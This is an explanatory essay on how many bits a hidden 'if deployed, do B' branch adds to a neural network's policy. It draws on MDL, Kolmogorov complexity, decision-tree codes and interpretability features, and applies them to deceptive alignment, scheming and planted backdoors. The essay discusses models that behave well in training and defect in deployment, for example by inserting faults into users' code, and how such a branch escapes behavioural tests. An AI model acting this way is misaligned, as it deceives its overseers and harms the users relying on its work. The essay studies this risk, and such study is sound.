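# The description-length cost of conditions on features a neural network already represents

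## What does it mean for a condition to be cheap in description length?

The description length of a policy is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. A policy here is a rule that fixes what an AI system does in each situation, and the code can be a programming language or any other fixed way of turning descriptions into strings of zeros and ones. Neural network researchers use description length as a measure of simplicity, because many of them think that training leans towards simple solutions when several fit the training data equally well. This matters for AI safety because a system that behaves well during training and differently afterwards seems to need a longer description than one that always behaves well, so a lean towards simplicity would make training less likely to produce the first kind of system. Researchers disagree about how much longer the description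 has to be.

Two policies serve as the example throughout. The unconditional policy, U, is "follow instructions". The conditional policy, C, is "if deployed, do B; otherwise follow instructions". "Deployed" means in use by outside users after training, and B is some other behaviour, such as inserting faults into the code that users ask for. "If deployed" is C's condition, and the condition and B together form a branch. The model is not deployed during training, so the condition is false on every training input and C produces the same outputs as U. C's branch is therefore a silent branch, meaning one that changes no training output.

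C does not specify why a network would contain such a branch. The reason that worries safety researchers most is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Someone could also plant C as a backdoor, and its description length would be calculated the same way.

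### Why the training data leave the choice open

Policies can behave the same way in training and differently later without any deception. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, and they lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can both score well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which setting results from training depends on inductive biases, meaning the built-in leanings of the network and the training procedure, and on chance effects such as the random starting values.

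Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a version of this for the testing of AI systems. If an evaluator sees a model's behaviour only on a finite set of interaction histories, and two policies act identically on all of them, then both policies generate the same data with the same probabilities, and no test of behaviour on those histories can distinguish them. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The result is relevant here because Santos-Grueiro allows for an exception, in which something other than the observed behaviour, such as an inductive bias, may still determine what happens outside the tested histories.

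More varied training sometimes solves the problem. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where apples increase reward, monsters reduce it, and shields protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and in longer test episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes, the full test length.

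The longer episodes helped because they contained situations in which the two goals required different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Such a level never provides a training signal against the wrong goal. The paper proves that an idealised training method, in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal. The proof requires that the adversary have access to levels where the goals diverge. The paper says other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

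U and C behave the same in every environment where the condition is false, so adding more such environments does not help distinguish them. An environment that imitated deployment closely enough to make the condition true would distinguish them immediately. Without one, the choice between U and C has to depend on something other than the data.

### From bits to odds

Description length is one candidate measure, based on the idea that a regularity makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence.

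Grünwald compares hypotheses about data using a two-part code. The first part describes the hypothesis H and takes L(H) bits. The second part describes the data D with the help of the hypothesis and takes L(D|H) bits. The best hypothesis has the smallest total, L(H) + L(D|H). Suppose we fit a curve to scattered points. A straight line has a short description but misses many of the points, so the list of its errors is long. A curve that passes through every point has no errors to list, but its coefficients take many bits to describe. A curve of intermediate complexity usually gives the smallest total.

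The second part of the code has length L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). If a hypothesis gives the data a probability of one in eight, the data take three bits to encode. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to neural networks, with the network's parameters as H. Minimizing the total length selects parameters that take more bits to describe only if they save at least that many extra bits on the data.

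A prior weights hypotheses before anyone has seen the data. A simplicity prior sets the weights from these lengths, giving H a weight of 2^(−L(H)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights behave like probabilities if the code is a prefix code, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all code words is at most 1 for any such code.

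Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the prior weight of a hypothesis by the probability of the data under it. That probability is 2^(−L(D|H)), so for the two policies:

odds of C against U = 2^(−(L(C) − L(U))) × 2^(−(L(D|C) − L(D|U)))

C and U produce the same outputs on all the training data. L(D|C) therefore equals L(D|U), the second factor is 1, and what remains is:

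odds of C against U = 2^(−(L(C) − L(U)))

In most learning problems the second factor outweighs the first. If one hypothesis needs a hundredth of a bit more per example than its rival, the difference is 10,000 bits after a million examples, and few differences in prior weight could make up for that. Between U and C the difference in fit stays at zero bits however long training runs, so their relative weight depends only on the prior.

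If the two-part code is used to pick a single winner, it selects U even when C is only one bit longer. If it is used as a prior, C still has half the weight of U, which is too much to ignore. Most of the argument about conditions that add few bits assumes the code is used as a prior, since any extra length would rule out C if only the shortest option were kept.

The formula can also become circular. Any probability distribution can be converted into a code that gives likelier things shorter codewords, so one could define "simple" as "probable", which would make the formula true by definition. Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs*, calls this "trivial simplicity" and distinguishes it from Occam's razor, the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simple by some independent standard are more likely to be true. The odds above are informative only if L comes from a code chosen on other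 grounds. As *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out, a prior over a network's weights determines both the measure of length and the corresponding inductive bias. Yang and colleagues note that it is still debated whether the training of very large networks follows Occam's razor.

### Features, world models and branches in a network

The remaining question is the size of L(C) − L(U), which depends on what a network contains before anyone adds the words "unless deployed". A network is a long chain of arithmetic and doesn't store U or C as a sentence. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with stored parameters and passes on the results, which are called the network's activations.

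A feature is a property of the input or the situation that the network computes somewhere along this chain. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word broadly, for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a network's internal representations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space. To read such a feature, one multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the products. The sum shows how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not as a universal law.

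A world model is the part of a network's learned computation that represents how the world is, including the network's own situation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and controls the motors. If the network computes the robot's position on a simplified floor plan and uses only that position to steer, the floor plan is its world model. Their real-life example is a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed.

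Researchers find such representations with a probe, a simple function (usually linear) that they train to predict some fact about the world from the activations. The probe has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could compute the fact itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues also check that an equally simple function of the raw input fails at the same task. If it succeeded, the information would already be easy to extract from the input, and the network would not have had to learn it.

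A computer program branches with an "if" statement. A network needs an equivalent, a gate that reads a feature and switches a behaviour on or off. For C, the gate would read a feature like "this is deployment" and switch on B when the feature is present.

### The length of a condition, with and without a world model

Kolmogorov complexity makes the comparison precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does this when given y as input. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe y as given "for free", meaning that its bits do not count towards K(x|y).

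A chain rule connects the two quantities:

K(x,y) = K(y) + K(x|y), up to small terms

To describe x and y together, one describes y first and then whatever y leaves open about x. Grünwald and Vitányi show that this rule holds up to a constant if the free input is the shortest program for y, but only up to a logarithmic term if the free input is y itself. For a y of a billion bits, the logarithm is about 30 bits, which is negligible compared with y but might not be compared with one short clause.

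Let W be the world model and q the condition "the model is in deployment", a computation that takes in the model's inputs and returns yes or no. A program that computes q from scratch has to describe what an AI model is, how training differs from ordinary use, and which signs in a conversation point to one or the other. All of that counts towards K(q). If W already includes a feature that tracks deployment, a program given W as input only has to specify which feature to read. Its length, K(q|W), doesn't count the length of W and can be far smaller than K(q).

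*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives an everyday parallel. A one-line dictionary entry can translate "horse" from English to Chinese because speakers of both languages already have the concept. For a culture that has never seen a horse, the entry would have to describe the animal's anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals. The reduction in description length, K(q) − K(q|W), is called the algorithmic mutual information between the condition q and the world model W, and is roughly the number of bits they have in common.

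If both policies come with the same world model W, the odds of C against U depend on the length of q given W, not its length from scratch. By the chain rule, a network with W and U takes K(W) + K(U|W) bits, and a network with W and C takes K(W) + K(C|W), so K(W) drops out of the difference, however large it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that q takes 5,000 bits from scratch and 20 bits given W, and ignore the bits for B. The odds of C are 2^(−5,000), effectively zero, on the first figure and about one in a million on the second. If following instructions did not require W to track deployment, the description of C would have to include that feature, and the extra length would move back towards 5,000 bits.

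No general method can compute K. Hu explains that exhibiting a program establishes an upper bound, but there is no general way to certify that no shorter one exists. A short program that reads the deployment feature would therefore prove an upper bound on the condition's description length, but a lower bound would be much harder to prove.

### Two views of the extra clause

On the first view, the extra clause adds almost nothing to the description length. A capable model has to understand deployment, training and its own situation anyway, so C needs only a pointer to something the world model already represents. Carlsmith argues this way about a model's goals. He counts only the description length that a goal adds once the model has the relevant concepts, and thinks this addition is very plausibly "extremely small".

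On the opposing view, even a small increase in description length counts against a condition. C needs everything that U needs, plus a gate and a link to B, and because the branch is inactive on the training data, the extra bits do not shorten the encoding of that data. A bias towards simplicity will therefore disfavour C, and more strongly if the branch also requires reasoning about when to act on it, which Carlsmith agrees could take additional parameters.

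## Why would testing an already represented feature add almost nothing?

The argument for a cheap condition has three premises. Any model capable enough to be useful has to contain a world model, so U and C both pay for one. That world model already contains a feature that tracks deployment. And a policy can refer to the feature instead of describing it a second time. If all of this holds, C adds only a pointer to the feature, a gate that reads it, and the behaviour B:

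L(C|W) − L(U|W) ≈ pointer + gate + L(B|W)

Here L(B|W) is the length of B given the world model W.

### What a capable model has to contain

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can pursue many different goals, each requiring several steps, without falling too far short of the best possible performance must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof gives an algorithm that approximates how the environment responds to actions, based on which actions the agent chooses for different goals. If the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how much planning a goal takes, the error is of order 1/√n, so goals four times as deep halve the bound on the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, to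 environments with chance events, and to less general agents.

C and U act identically in training, so if one needs a world model to do well there, so does the other. The theorem gives much weaker support to the claim that W contains a deployment feature. It is about how an environment responds to actions, which may be the same in training and in deployment. It also shows only that someone could compute a world model from the agent's choices, not that the network itself computes a single quantity that a gate could read. Without such a quantity, a short pointer has nothing to refer to.

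Evan Hubinger gave reasons for expecting the feature in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A language model has to predict machine learning papers, among much else, so it will learn a lot about how training works. A model that acts in the world also needs some representation of its own situation in order to plan. Hubinger thought that the language models of the time didn't know their own situation, and was unsure when training would start to reward that knowledge. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues say that such knowledge helps a model only minimally when the task is to predict text. For example, it might help the model predict how people selected the training data, or predict its own outputs where they appear in the data. They expect it to matter more under reinforcement learning,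 which trains a model by rewarding what it does. Probes can help to answer whether today's networks compute the feature.

### Splitting a model into three parts

The idea of a pointer into the world model comes from work on goals. Mark Xu's essay *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* distinguishes several types of model that do what training rewards. One type has the rewarded objective as its final goal. Another, which Xu calls corrigibly aligned, has as its final goal a robust pointer to a model of that objective. If the model of the objective improves, the behaviour improves too.

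Hubinger turned this into a calculation by treating a model as a sum of three parts:

complexity of the model ≈ world model + optimisation procedure + mesa-objective

The optimisation procedure is the machinery that works out how to achieve a goal, and the mesa-objective is the goal the trained model actually pursues. Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough to require a full understanding of what the trainers want. Aligned and deceptive models then need essentially the same world model and, because they have to accomplish the same tasks, essentially the same optimisation procedure. They differ only in the mesa-objective. For a model with the trainers' objective built in, the description has to include the whole objective. For a corrigibly aligned model, it has to include only the shortest pointer that reliably leads to that objective. For a deceptive model, it has to include only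 a simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because the model works out for itself that it should behave well in training.

Hubinger concludes that deception is the simplest option when the training objective is complicated enough, because the description of "gold coins" stays the same length however complicated the objective becomes. He doubts that real models divide so neatly into parts, but uses the division to make the reasoning concrete. His deceptive model has no stored "if deployed" clause, since its good behaviour follows from its goal. The part of his argument that applies to C is that components both models need don't affect the comparison.

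Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call the measure implied by this way of counting "description complexity given a good world model". Almost all the difficulty of predicting the next word lies in modelling the world, so once a model can do that, the goal of minimising prediction error is almost trivial to encode. In their view, "satisfy human preferences" remains complex even with a perfect world model, because the model still has to specify how to get from basic facts about reality to what people prefer.

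They also discuss a case that is closer to a condition. Suppose we want a language model to write as a very helpful assistant would. We can put a description of the assistant in the prompt, so the model's weights (its parameters) don't have to contain it. Or we can fine-tune the model with human feedback until it always writes that way. The weights then have to store the description, which adds its full complexity to the model's description length. The same division applies to C. Evidence that the model is in deployment comes with the input and adds nothing to the description length, but the rule for acting on that evidence has to be in the weights.

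### Carlsmith's two estimates

In 2023 Carlsmith estimated how much a simpler goal could save. He mostly uses parameter simplicity, which measures an algorithm by how many of the network's parameters it takes up. He first leaves the world model aside and estimates how many parameters it takes to represent a concept like honesty at all. He assumes a network with a trillion parameters, of which at most 1%, or ten billion, represent concepts of that complexity. If the network has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters. A model whose goal took a single parameter could therefore save at most 999,999 parameters by leaving honesty out, about a millionth of its capacity. Carlsmith considers the estimate quite conservative. However, the limit applies to the average concept, and an unusually complicated one could take more.

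The second estimate takes the world model as given and counts only the bits needed to point at a concept. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts, roughly a million billion, that could serve as goals. We can give each one a different string of 50 bits, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing at an average concept takes at most 50 parameters more than pointing at the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of the network. The assumed number of concepts hardly matters, because doubling it adds only one bit.

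Carlsmith expects the details of this argument to be tricky, and it depends on the network's internal code being reasonably efficient. The odds of C against U also depend on the absolute number of bits, so 50 bits can have a large effect on them even though 50 is a tiny fraction of a trillion.

A complicated concept does not need a complicated pointer. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take far more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it is not obvious that aiming at wabi-sabi takes more parameters than aiming at pleasure. One could imagine a database that stores simpler concepts at earlier locations, with pleasure at 15 and wabi-sabi at 125,355. In binary, these addresses take 4 and 17 bits, a difference of 13 bits, although the concepts might differ by thousands of parameters.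 Carlsmith warns against relying on the database picture, and it does not guarantee that simple concepts get short addresses.

### From goals to conditions

These estimates are for pointers to goals, so applying them to a clause like "if deployed" is an extrapolation. Some differences between the two cases increase the description length and others reduce it.

The clearest difference is that every model in Hubinger's split has a place for an objective, while U has no place for a condition. Replacing one goal with another therefore adds only the difference in length between two pointers, which is zero if they are equally long. Adding a condition takes more bits, because C has to add a place for it and specify the whole pointer and a gate. Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits still applies because it is the length of a complete address in his example, but the added length can no longer fall to zero.

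A condition is simpler to implement than a goal. A goal has to guide planning, so the network has to compare possible futures by how well they satisfy it. Carlsmith admits that the description length added by repurposing a concept in this way is even harder to estimate than that of the concept itself. For a condition, the network only has to determine whether it holds in the present situation. If the network represents deployment as a direction in its activations, it can do this with a weighted sum and a threshold.

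The extension is weakest where it moves from having a concept to applying it. Carlsmith's database holds concepts such as reward and honesty. A network could likewise have learned from its training data what deployment is without computing, on each input, whether it is in deployment now. A pointer to the general concept would then not be enough to determine when the gate opens, and C would have to include an instruction to work out whether the network is in deployment.

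That instruction might still be short. Hubinger distinguishes what a network stores in its weights from what it computes in its activations. He argues that a deceptive model needs no weights that spell out what its trainers want, because it can infer this from its world model when needed. A model that already reasons well about other questions could infer in the same way whether it is in deployment. The description would stay short, but the model would need extra computation on every input where it checked. So the figures for goals carry over fairly well when the network routinely computes the deployment feature. Otherwise C has to cover a short instruction plus running time or, in the worst case, the entire feature.

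### How exact does the pointer have to be?

Hubinger thinks that pointers can be long. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he considers a model whose goal refers to whatever its trainers want. The pointer could pick out what a certain computer has stored, what a certain person says, or what the person sitting in a certain chair says. These usually give the same answer, but in unusual situations they differ, and a model with the wrong pointer then performs worse in training. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. This short rule mostly works, but a duckling raised by people needs a longer one to find its mother.

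Getting the pointer right therefore takes many corrections, each of which helps less than the one before. In *Sticky goals*, a proposal for an experiment, Hubinger adds that a pointer becomes harder to create as the training objective becomes more complex, while turning a model's existing goals into long-term ones stays about equally hard. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues likewise think that a model may need many bits to specify where human preferences are in its world model.

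One reader argued the opposite in a comment below the talk. A deceptive model has to do exactly what training rewards, so its world model has to contain a full specification of the training objective and a way for its planning to refer to it. An aligned model with the same world model could use that same reference as its goal, so its objective would be about as short as the deceptive model's. Carlsmith similarly suggests that a goal might be little more than "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept the model already has.

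The disagreement is over whether the world model contains an item that matches the target closely enough. If it does, the pointer only needs to contain an address. If it contains several items that nearly match, the pointer must also contain corrections, whose length depends on the required accuracy. That accuracy could be very high for a goal that governs behaviour throughout a varied training process, so Hubinger's position is more convincing for such a goal than for one that training rarely tests.

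C's condition faces much less of this pressure, because training never tests whether the model would classify real deployment correctly. Suppose the pointer picks out "a paying customer is reading this" when "deployed" would have been more accurate. The model would then fail to switch to B for users on a free plan. Training would not reveal that error, so nothing would force the pointer to become longer.

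Errors in the other direction do matter, because if the condition came out true on a training input, the model would do B there and training would penalise it. The pointer therefore has to pick out something absent from all the training data. Many features could meet this requirement, including "real people will act on this answer", "nobody is grading this" and "the date is later than my training data". Each gives a slightly different policy, but someone who worries about C presumably worries about all of them, so their prior weights add together.

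Hubinger makes a related point about goals with the analogy of a believer who wants to follow the Bible. If several copies contain the same text, the believer can consult any of them, and saying "one of these" takes fewer bits than naming a particular copy. Similarly, if eight features have equally long addresses and any of them would do, specifying "any of these eight" takes three fewer bits than specifying a particular one. With hundreds of interchangeable features, the saving would be about eight bits or more.

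If trainers imitate deployment during training, the pointer also has to exclude the imitation. Hubinger guessed that such training would often leave the deceptive model in place but make it more cautious, so that it waited until it was very sure it was in deployment. He regards this as a simple change. For a gate, it would mean a higher threshold on the same feature, which takes few additional bits. A higher threshold would not work if the imitation were so good that the feature responded equally strongly to it and to real deployment. C would then have to draw a distinction that W does not contain, so a short pointer would no longer be enough.

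The view that pointers are short therefore fits a silent branch better, as long as the network already has a suitable feature. A schemer might want a more accurate pointer, since acting at the wrong moment could expose it, but that doesn't make the description of C any longer. A policy with a crude condition is just as valid a hypothesis about the training data as one with an exact condition.

### The behaviour has a cost of its own

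A branch can take many bits to describe even when its condition takes few. If B is "print this particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses", then L(B|W) is about 1,000 bits, because a world model does not help to describe a random sequence it has never encountered. C would therefore take about 1,000 bits even if its condition took only one.

If B is inserting faults into code, however, it needs little more than a reference to faulty code, because a network that can write correct programs and find mistakes in them already represents much of what separates good code from faulty code. Hubinger mentions that language models sometimes reproduce a common bug even when they can, in some sense, write the function correctly. If B is instead "pursue goal G", Carlsmith's estimate applies directly. With his invented number of concepts, C would need a gate and two addresses of about 50 bits each, one for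 the condition and one for the goal. The existing optimisation procedure could then work out how to pursue G.

Fine-tuning researchers similarly distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) examines whether further training makes a model more likely to produce behaviours it could already produce, or expands the set of behaviours it can reach. The training method does not determine which of these happens. Demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced unaided, and reinforcement learning can merely amplify what the base model could already do.

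Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference in bits. Imagine two people who start with identical copies of a model. One has a set of questions and answers, and the other has only the questions. The first person sends the answers one at a time, using the current model's predictions to shorten each message, and both then train their copies on that answer. Adding up the messages gives the total number of bits sent. From this total one subtracts the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new answers. The remainder, the excess description length, is the useful information that training has put into the model:

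excess description length = Σ (loss on each answer before training on it − average loss of the final model on new answers)

Loss here is the number of bits needed to encode an answer. It depends on the training method as well as the behaviour, so it does not give L(B|W) exactly, but it suggests what makes L(B|W) small. If the right behaviour is one of a few that the model already has, a handful of examples may be enough to select it. If the behaviour has many parts that the model lacks, training has to cover all of them before the model can perform it reliably. The model's score before training does not settle which case applies, because a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same score.

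A few hundred bits can be enough to improve a language model's mathematics. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on school-level word problems. Their method builds every change to the network from its existing weights and some fixed random matrices, and trains only a few numbers that control the mixture. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Anyone who has the original model and the short program that applies the method can rebuild the improved model from those numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. That size is therefore close to a direct upper bound on the length of the behaviour given W.

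Morris and colleagues suggest that the network already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. Larger models generally needed smaller updates, which fits that explanation. Training on worked solutions was much less efficient and reached only 83% with 13 parameters. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems before. The experiments cover only mathematics, and they don't measure the description length of a gate because the new behaviour is always on. A length of 208 bits is also not trivial under a simplicity prior, although a better code might shorten it.

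Another experiment separates reasoning behaviour from the decision about when to use it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares base models with "thinking" models, which are trained further to reason at length before answering. The researchers tried to reproduce the difference by steering a base model with directions from its own activations, using rules taken from the thinking model to decide when to apply them. For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered roughly 76% of the performance while steering only about 5–12% of the tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. It worked much less well for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Most of the reasoning behaviour seems to have been available before reinforcement learning, which mainly taught the models when to use it. The experiment does not measure how many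 bits learning the timing required.

Training cannot be relied on to supply a missing B for a silent branch. Donoway and colleagues show that if a rule saves Δ bits per example on a fraction π of the data, learning it improves average performance by about π × Δ bits per example. For a silent branch, π is zero in training, so building any part of B for the branch does not improve training performance. If the branch arises without outside help, B has to be something the network already represents or can easily derive. Someone who plants a backdoor can avoid this restriction by adding training examples on which B is true, and so teach the network a B as complicated as they like.

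## How many bits does one condition cost, and how far do they lower its odds?

Carlsmith's 50 bits were for a pointer to a goal. To measure a whole branch, we need a code that can also describe conditions. Quinlan and Rivest (1989) gave one in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*. They worked out how many bits it takes to write down a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of tests to an object and assigns it a class based on the results. Each test is a condition, so we can use their code to calculate how many bits one more condition adds.

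### One more question in a decision tree

Their example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings. Four attributes describe each morning (outlook, temperature, humidity and wind), and a last column records whether it suited an unspecified activity. A sender and a receiver both have the table, but the receiver's copy lacks the last column. The sender can transmit a decision tree that predicts the column, followed by a list of the exceptions, the mornings on which the tree is wrong. As in any two-part code, the best tree is the one that minimizes the combined length of the tree and the exceptions.

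The code describes the tree from the top down. A leaf, where the questions stop, is a 0 followed by an answer. A question is a 1, followed by the name of an attribute and then the code for what each reply leads to. Naming one of n attributes takes log₂ n bits. With four attributes, naming the first takes two bits, and naming the next takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, because the first doesn't need to be asked about again.

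The tutorial page *Decision Trees / Classification Trees* explains why one bit is an efficient way to encode each node's type. A tree of yes-or-no questions always has exactly one more leaf than questions, so questions and leaves are almost equally common.

Suppose we replace a leaf with a yes-or-no question that leads to two new leaves. With two possible answers, the old leaf took two bits. The new piece takes one bit for its type, log₂ n bits for the attribute and two bits for each leaf:

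added length = (1 + log₂ n + 4) − 2 = log₂ n + 3 bits

Quinlan and Rivest's general formula is log₂ n + 2v − 1 bits for an attribute with v possible values. They note that a question would be useless if both replies led to the same answer. So the second answer follows from the first, and a slightly better code could leave it out.

### When do the data repay a branch?

A question is worth including if it shortens the list of exceptions by more than it lengthens the tree. Nine of the 14 mornings were suitable, so a tree that always answers "suitable" has five exceptions. To list them, the sender states how many there are and then which of the 2,002 possible sets of five mornings they are. By the paper's formula, this takes log₂ 8 + log₂ 2,002, or about 14.0 bits. Splitting the mornings by humidity leaves three exceptions among the seven humid mornings and one among the other seven, which take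 11.9 bits to list. The split isn't worth including, because it shortens the list by about two bits but lengthens the tree by five.

Humidity is the most promising attribute in the table, but Quinlan and Rivest conclude that even splitting on humidity is not worthwhile. A tree that classifies all 14 mornings correctly is worse still, because it needs 23.8 bits in total, while sending the column of classes directly takes 14.

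With more data, the split would be worth including. For 140 mornings in the same proportions, the same formulas give a saving of about 19.5 bits, and the split would still add only five. (Quinlan and Rivest do not work out this larger case.) In general, if a branch adds b bits and saves Δ bits per example on a fraction π of the examples, its savings equal the bits it adds after b/(πΔ) examples. A 50-bit branch that saves one bit on one example in a million reaches that point after 50 million examples. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so even conditions that are very rarely true can save more bits than they add.

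A condition that is never true can't shorten the message. Suppose we add a fifth attribute to the table, "deployed", with the value "no" in all 14 rows. A question about it puts every morning into the same group, so the list of exceptions stays the same length while the tree grows by log₂ 5 + 3, or about 5.3 bits. A million more rows with "no" in that column would not help. Quinlan and Rivest first build a large tree, then turn questions back into leaves wherever this shortens the message, which would remove this question.

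Quinlan and Rivest's code may be too strict about branches. On a data set called Endgame, it produced a tree with 15 leaves and an error rate of 17.9% on new examples, while a rival method averaged 62.6 leaves and 13.6%. When they counted every bit of the exceptions twice, their tree grew to 35 leaves and the error rate fell to 11.5%. They suspect that their way of writing trees wastes some bits, which would make useful branches seem to need more bits than they save. Reweighting the exceptions doesn't help a silent branch, though, because it saves no exception bits.

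### The same branch in a network

A code for policies can follow the same pattern. The code below and the figures derived from it are illustrative calculations, not published results. Each policy starts with "follow instructions", and a list of branches follows. A flag of 1 announces a branch and a flag of 0 ends the list. The description of a branch gives the number of a feature, the number of a behaviour, and one bit for polarity, meaning whether the behaviour switches on when the feature is present or when it is absent. U and C both need the final 0, so it drops out of the difference:

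L(C) − L(U) = 1 (flag) + 1 (polarity) + log₂ N + log₂ M

N is the number of features and M is the number of behaviours that the network can already produce.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about the size of N. The researchers extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The three lists had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, according to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. If N is 2²⁰, about the length of the shortest list, naming a feature takes 20 bits. M is much harder to estimate, but if it is also 2²⁰, the branch takes 1 + 1 + 20 + 20 = 42 bits.

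The total depends little on these guesses. Using the list of 34 million features would add five bits. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, think that large models use at least hundreds of millions of features, and a list of a billion would add ten bits.

Rules of this form work in real models. The software for *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) lets users attach rules such as "if C1 then B1" to a language model. The user supplies one direction in activation space for the condition and another for the behaviour, sets a threshold, and chooses whether the rule applies above or below it. This last choice corresponds to the polarity bit.

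A rule in this software also needs a threshold, which the 42 bits leave out. Quinlan and Rivest make the same addition for attributes such as age, where a question has to name a cut-off ("is age below 40?") as well as the attribute. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees* describes a scheme that uses one bit for a cut-off at the median of the known values, three bits each for the quartiles and five each for the points halfway between them. The 42 bits also leave out which layers the software should read and change, and how strongly it should push. If we allow five bits each for the threshold and the strength, and six bits each for two choices among 64 layers, the total comes to 64 bits, which is about half as much again but still a very short description.

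Stored as ordinary weights, the gate is far longer. The simplest version is a single neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, subtracts a threshold, and passes on the result only if it is positive. A second set of weights then turns that result into a push towards B. The first set of weights is a read vector, the second is a write vector, and each has as many entries as the network has activations at that point, a number called its width. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* puts the width of Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, at about 8,200. At a width of 8,192:

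8,192 (read) + 8,192 (write) + 1 (threshold) = 16,385 numbers

16,385 × 16 bits = 262,160 bits

The same branch therefore takes 42 bits in one code and about 262,000 in the other.

### Why the two codes differ so much

The short code refers to features and behaviours by address. "Feature 723,114" is enough because the decoder already has the lists. A network has no such list. A neuron responds to a feature only if its own read weights line up with the feature's direction, even if another neuron already reads that feature. Every gate that uses the feature therefore stores its own copy of the direction.

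Most of the bits in that copy are unnecessary. If only about a million directions matter, 20 bits are enough to choose among them, while 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can distinguish far more directions than the network will ever use. We could store only the sign of each number, using one bit per number. For a direction with random, bell-curve entries, the vector of signs still has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. A gate with one-bit weights and a 16-bit threshold takes 16,400 bits, about a sixteenth of the first figure.

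There is a further correction for settings that do the same job. The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function is simple if it has one short program, but also if it has a great many longer ones. It proposes adding up the weights of all programs that compute a function f:

complexity of f = −log₂ Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that compute f

Two 17-bit programs then count as much as one 16-bit program, and 256 equally long programs count as much as one that is 8 bits shorter. If each of the gate's 16-bit numbers could take any of 4,096 values without changing what the gate does, 12 of the 16 bits in each number would be free, and the gate's effective length would fall from 262,160 bits to 65,540.

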